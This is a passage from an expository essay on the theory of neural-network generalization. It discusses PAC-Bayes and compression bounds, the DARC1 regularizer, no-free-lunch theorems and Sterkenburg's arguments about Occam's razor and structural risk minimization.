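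They also calculated how much each measure typically differed between two networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. The networks came from three designs and two data sets, with a range of learning rates, both optimizers and two rules for when to stop training. Converted from logarithms, the typical factors are:

| Measure | Typical factor between two networks |
|---|---|
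| Number of weights | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, scaled to each weight | 1.1 |
| PAC-Bayes, original form | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 3 × 10²⁸ |

The number of weights is perfectly stable because training doesn't change it, but it predicts the gap poorly. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability is necessary for a useful measure but not sufficient. The scaled PAC-Bayes measure was also quite stable, so their criticism applies much more strongly to some measures than to others.

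The original PAC-Bayes measure has a different problem. It had nearly the same value when the same network design was trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST and its test error falls more slowly as data are added. Jiang and colleagues could not have noticed this because they ranked networks within one data set at a time.

### Do compression bounds explain generalization?

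Sanae Lotfi and colleagues argued in 2022 that their compression bounds were tight enough to explain why networks generalize. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author, argued more broadly in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that a learning method can safely use a very flexible model class if it has a soft preference for simple functions. The method can still choose a complicated function when the data require one.

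A polynomial of high degree illustrates this idea if its training loss includes a penalty that grows quickly with each higher power of the input. The polynomial will follow a simple trend smoothly, because using the high powers would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. It can also fit pure noise if nothing simpler fits. In Wilson's view, large networks behave similarly, so their ability to fit random labels is not mysterious. Bounds based on description length suit this view, because they can take different values for real and random labels.

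Zhang and Louis reply that a tight bound can still give the wrong explanation. They split the bound of Lotfi and colleagues into the compressed network's training error and a penalty for its description length. The training error was large, and it rose toward the test error as the training set grew. Ordinary networks have almost no training error, so much of the bound's tightness comes from an error that the original networks lack. The description length stayed almost the same as the training set grew, although one might expect a network to absorb more information from more data.

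The first objection is stronger. Classical theory predicts that training error rises to meet test error when the model class is small, so the bound explains the compressed network's small gap well, but it doesn't explain why the original network makes fewer mistakes. The constant description length is a weaker objection because a fixed number of bits can be enough for a good solution, and the bound on the gap then shrinks as examples are added.

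Some of the dispute is about what an explanation should do. Dziugaite and colleagues describe two extremes. A VC-dimension bound depends on very little about the network or the data, but it predicts poorly. A test-set bound predicts well but depends on every detail of the trained network, so it doesn't explain in general why training works. Compression bounds, which lie in between, explain why a network that compresses well and fits its data must have a small gap, but not why training finds such networks.

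### A bound that tracks the difficulty of the data

Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Louis published in 2020. It concerns functions and not weights. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights labels all *n* training examples correctly. For a problem with two classes, draw a function at random from those that fit the training data, with the probabilities that random weights would give them. With high probability, its expected risk R satisfies

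−ln(1 − R) < ( ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

where δ is the probability of failure over training sets and γ the probability of failure over the random choice of function. For 10,000 examples, with δ and γ both 0.05 and ln(1/P) = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 0.10 and the risk is below 10%. If the labels are coin flips, P is typically no more than 1 in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The bound is then just above 50%, as it should be.

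This bound put the three data sets in the right order and reflected how quickly the error fell on each. It also rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels. In another test, they rearranged the pixels of MNIST images and trained a network in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before:

| Arrangement of pixels | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 3% | 14.2% |
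| Same rearrangement for all images | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Independent random rearrangements | 49% to 50% | 53.2% |

The order of the pixels doesn't matter to such a network as long as it is consistent, and the bound correctly stayed the same.

However, the bound is stable partly because it doesn't depend on how the network is trained, so a developer can't use it to choose an optimizer or learning rate. To estimate P, researchers approximate the network with an infinitely wide one, which leaves out how real networks learn useful features from their data. The guarantee also applies to a randomly chosen function, not to the network a developer would use. Zhang and Louis accept these limits and recommend the bound as a reference for testing other measures.

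### A penalty derived from theory

Theory can also guide a developer by suggesting changes to training. Kawaguchi and colleagues tested one such change, a regularizer called DARC1. Their starting point is the same idea as Rademacher complexity, which is high when some function in a class can match random signs. The simplest version drops the signs and penalizes large scores. A network gives each image a score for every class, and the penalty for a batch of images is

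0.001 × the largest value, over all classes, of the sum of the absolute scores for that class

The method adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss. It takes almost no extra computation because training already calculates the scores.

On CIFAR-10, the test error fell from 3.52% to 3.43%, which is nine fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. If each network were right on about 100 images that the other got wrong, chance alone would produce differences of around 14 mistakes. On MNIST, the error fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, or six images. These results are consistent with a small benefit or with none.

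They also ran ten trials in settings that needed less compute. On average, DARC1 gave a relative reduction in error of 3% on CIFAR-10, 5% on MNIST, and 11% on MNIST without data augmentation (adding shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of the images). The paper lists standard deviations of 0.61 to 0.79 for the error ratios, which would be far larger than these improvements. But those figures are hard to reconcile with the errors of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which varied by only 0.17 points around 7.11%. The trials therefore give some reason to think the penalty helps slightly.

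Even a reliable improvement would be weak evidence for the theory, because the size of the scores, which DARC1 penalizes, was a poor guide to the error. On MNIST without augmentation, DARC1 reduced the penalized quantity from 17.2 to 1.3 and the error from 0.53% to about 0.47%. Augmentation alone reduced the quantity only to 8.9 but cut the error to 0.28%. A developer who used this quantity to choose between DARC1 and augmentation would pick DARC1, which had the higher error. Kawaguchi and colleagues themselves note that statistical learning theory isn't needed to see why smoother functions help.

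### No free lunch

DARC1 and description-length bounds favor functions that are simple in some sense. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to imply that nothing could justify this preference.

Suppose there are eight possible inputs and two possible labels, and a training set contains the correct labels for five of the inputs. The other three inputs can be labeled in eight ways. Any prediction for one of these three inputs is right in four of the eight labelings. Averaged over all eight, every learning method therefore has an error rate of 50% on the unseen inputs, whether it prefers the simplest function or the most complicated.

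The skeptical conclusion is that all learning methods equally lack justification. This resembles David Hume's problem of induction, the problem of how to justify expecting the future to resemble the past.

Kawaguchi and colleagues reply, as they do to other worst-case results, that a practitioner's own problem may be easier, but this doesn't justify any particular method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, question the skeptic's demand that a learning method work from data alone. Many standard methods also require a model class, which expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. It is reasonable to ask only that such a method do as well as possible relative to the class it is given.

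Standard methods can meet that demand if the class is small enough. Suppose that the training risk of every function in the class is within ε of its expected risk. Let f be the function with the lowest training risk, and f* the one with the lowest expected risk. Then

R(f) ≤ R_S(f) + ε ≤ R_S(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε

The middle step holds because f has the lowest training risk. With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε is about 1.0 percentage point, so the chosen function is at most 2.1 points worse than the best in the class. The no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict this, because even the best function in the class may be wrong half the time.

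### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) derives a qualified version of it from the guarantee above. The guarantee holds for every distribution only if the model class has a finite VC dimension, and it is stronger when the dimension is lower. So a developer who wants the guarantee has a reason to choose a simpler class.

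This means-ends argument assumes only that the developer wants a method with a guarantee, not that the world is simple. Like the finite-class bound, it concerns the simplicity of the class rather than of any single function.

A smaller class makes it easier to find the best function in it, but that function may be worse than the best one in a larger class. If we always preferred the simpler class, we would end up with a class of one function, such as a program that always answers "cat", which is useless. Sterkenburg therefore says that prior knowledge has to limit how far we favor simplicity.

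Modern networks pose a further difficulty, because developers choose large, general-purpose classes and make few explicit assumptions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel with the same main title, extends the argument to methods that trade fit for simplicity during training. The method he analyzes is structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974. The developer lists a sequence of classes F₁, F₂ and so on, gives each one a weight wₖ, and makes sure that the weights add up to at most 1. The method then picks the function with the lowest value of

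training risk + c × √( (VC(Fₖ) + ln(1/wₖ) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

where c is a constant. Suppose that the classes separate points in the plane using polynomials of increasing degree. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05, c = 1 and a weight of 1/2ᵏ for degree *k*, the result might be:

| Degree | VC dimension | Lowest training risk | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12.0% | 2.6 points | 14.6% |
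| 2 | 6 | 7.0% | 3.2 points | 10.2% |
| 10 | 66 | 6.5% | 8.7 points | 15.2% |

The method chooses degree 2 because moving to degree 10 improves the fit by less than it increases the penalty. The class of all polynomials has infinite VC dimension, so no single bound covers the whole class, but the method still has a guarantee for whichever function it picks. Sterkenburg argues that a developer who wants such guarantees has to trade fit for simplicity in this way, and that this reason for preferring simplicity doesn't depend on taste or on assuming that the truth is simple.

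The argument gives only limited support for choosing one model over another, because the developer chooses the sequence of classes and their weights. A different sequence can favor different functions and have an equally valid guarantee. The penalties in ordinary network training also don't follow this formula. In the experiments with random labels, networks trained without explicit penalties still did well on real images.

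### Choosing the model class

The theory helps most when a developer has few examples and knows the problem well. The best function in a small class is then easy to find, and a high training error shows that the class is a bad choice. If the lowest training error in a class of 1,000 functions is 40%, and ε is 1 point, the developer knows that every function in the class is poor and can try another class. When a large network makes no training errors, its training error can't show whether the network is a bad choice.

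With a large network, the developer should usually compare candidates on held-out data. A test on 10,000 examples estimates the error rates of 1,000 candidates to within about 2 percentage points, without assuming which ones are simple. If labels are too scarce for a small test set, a sharpness measure may be better than nothing, provided the developer keeps the data set and optimizer fixed. A scaling law is more useful than any of these measures for deciding how large a language model should be.

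Held-out data can only compare models that someone has thought of training. Ideas about complexity have sometimes helped people decide which models to train. When Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced convolutional networks for reading handwritten digits in 1989, they tried to reduce the number of free parameters without losing too much of the network's computing power. As Sterkenburg notes, they justified this by pointing to the lower VC dimension. But they also needed to know which parameters a network could do without when processing images. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, which makes sense because a pen stroke looks much the same wherever it appears.

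Kawaguchi and colleagues observe that many successful designs use this kind of knowledge about a problem's physical properties. People often seem to find a good design after trying relatively few, which also keeps the penalty for searching on validation data small. The paper also leaves open how people do this.
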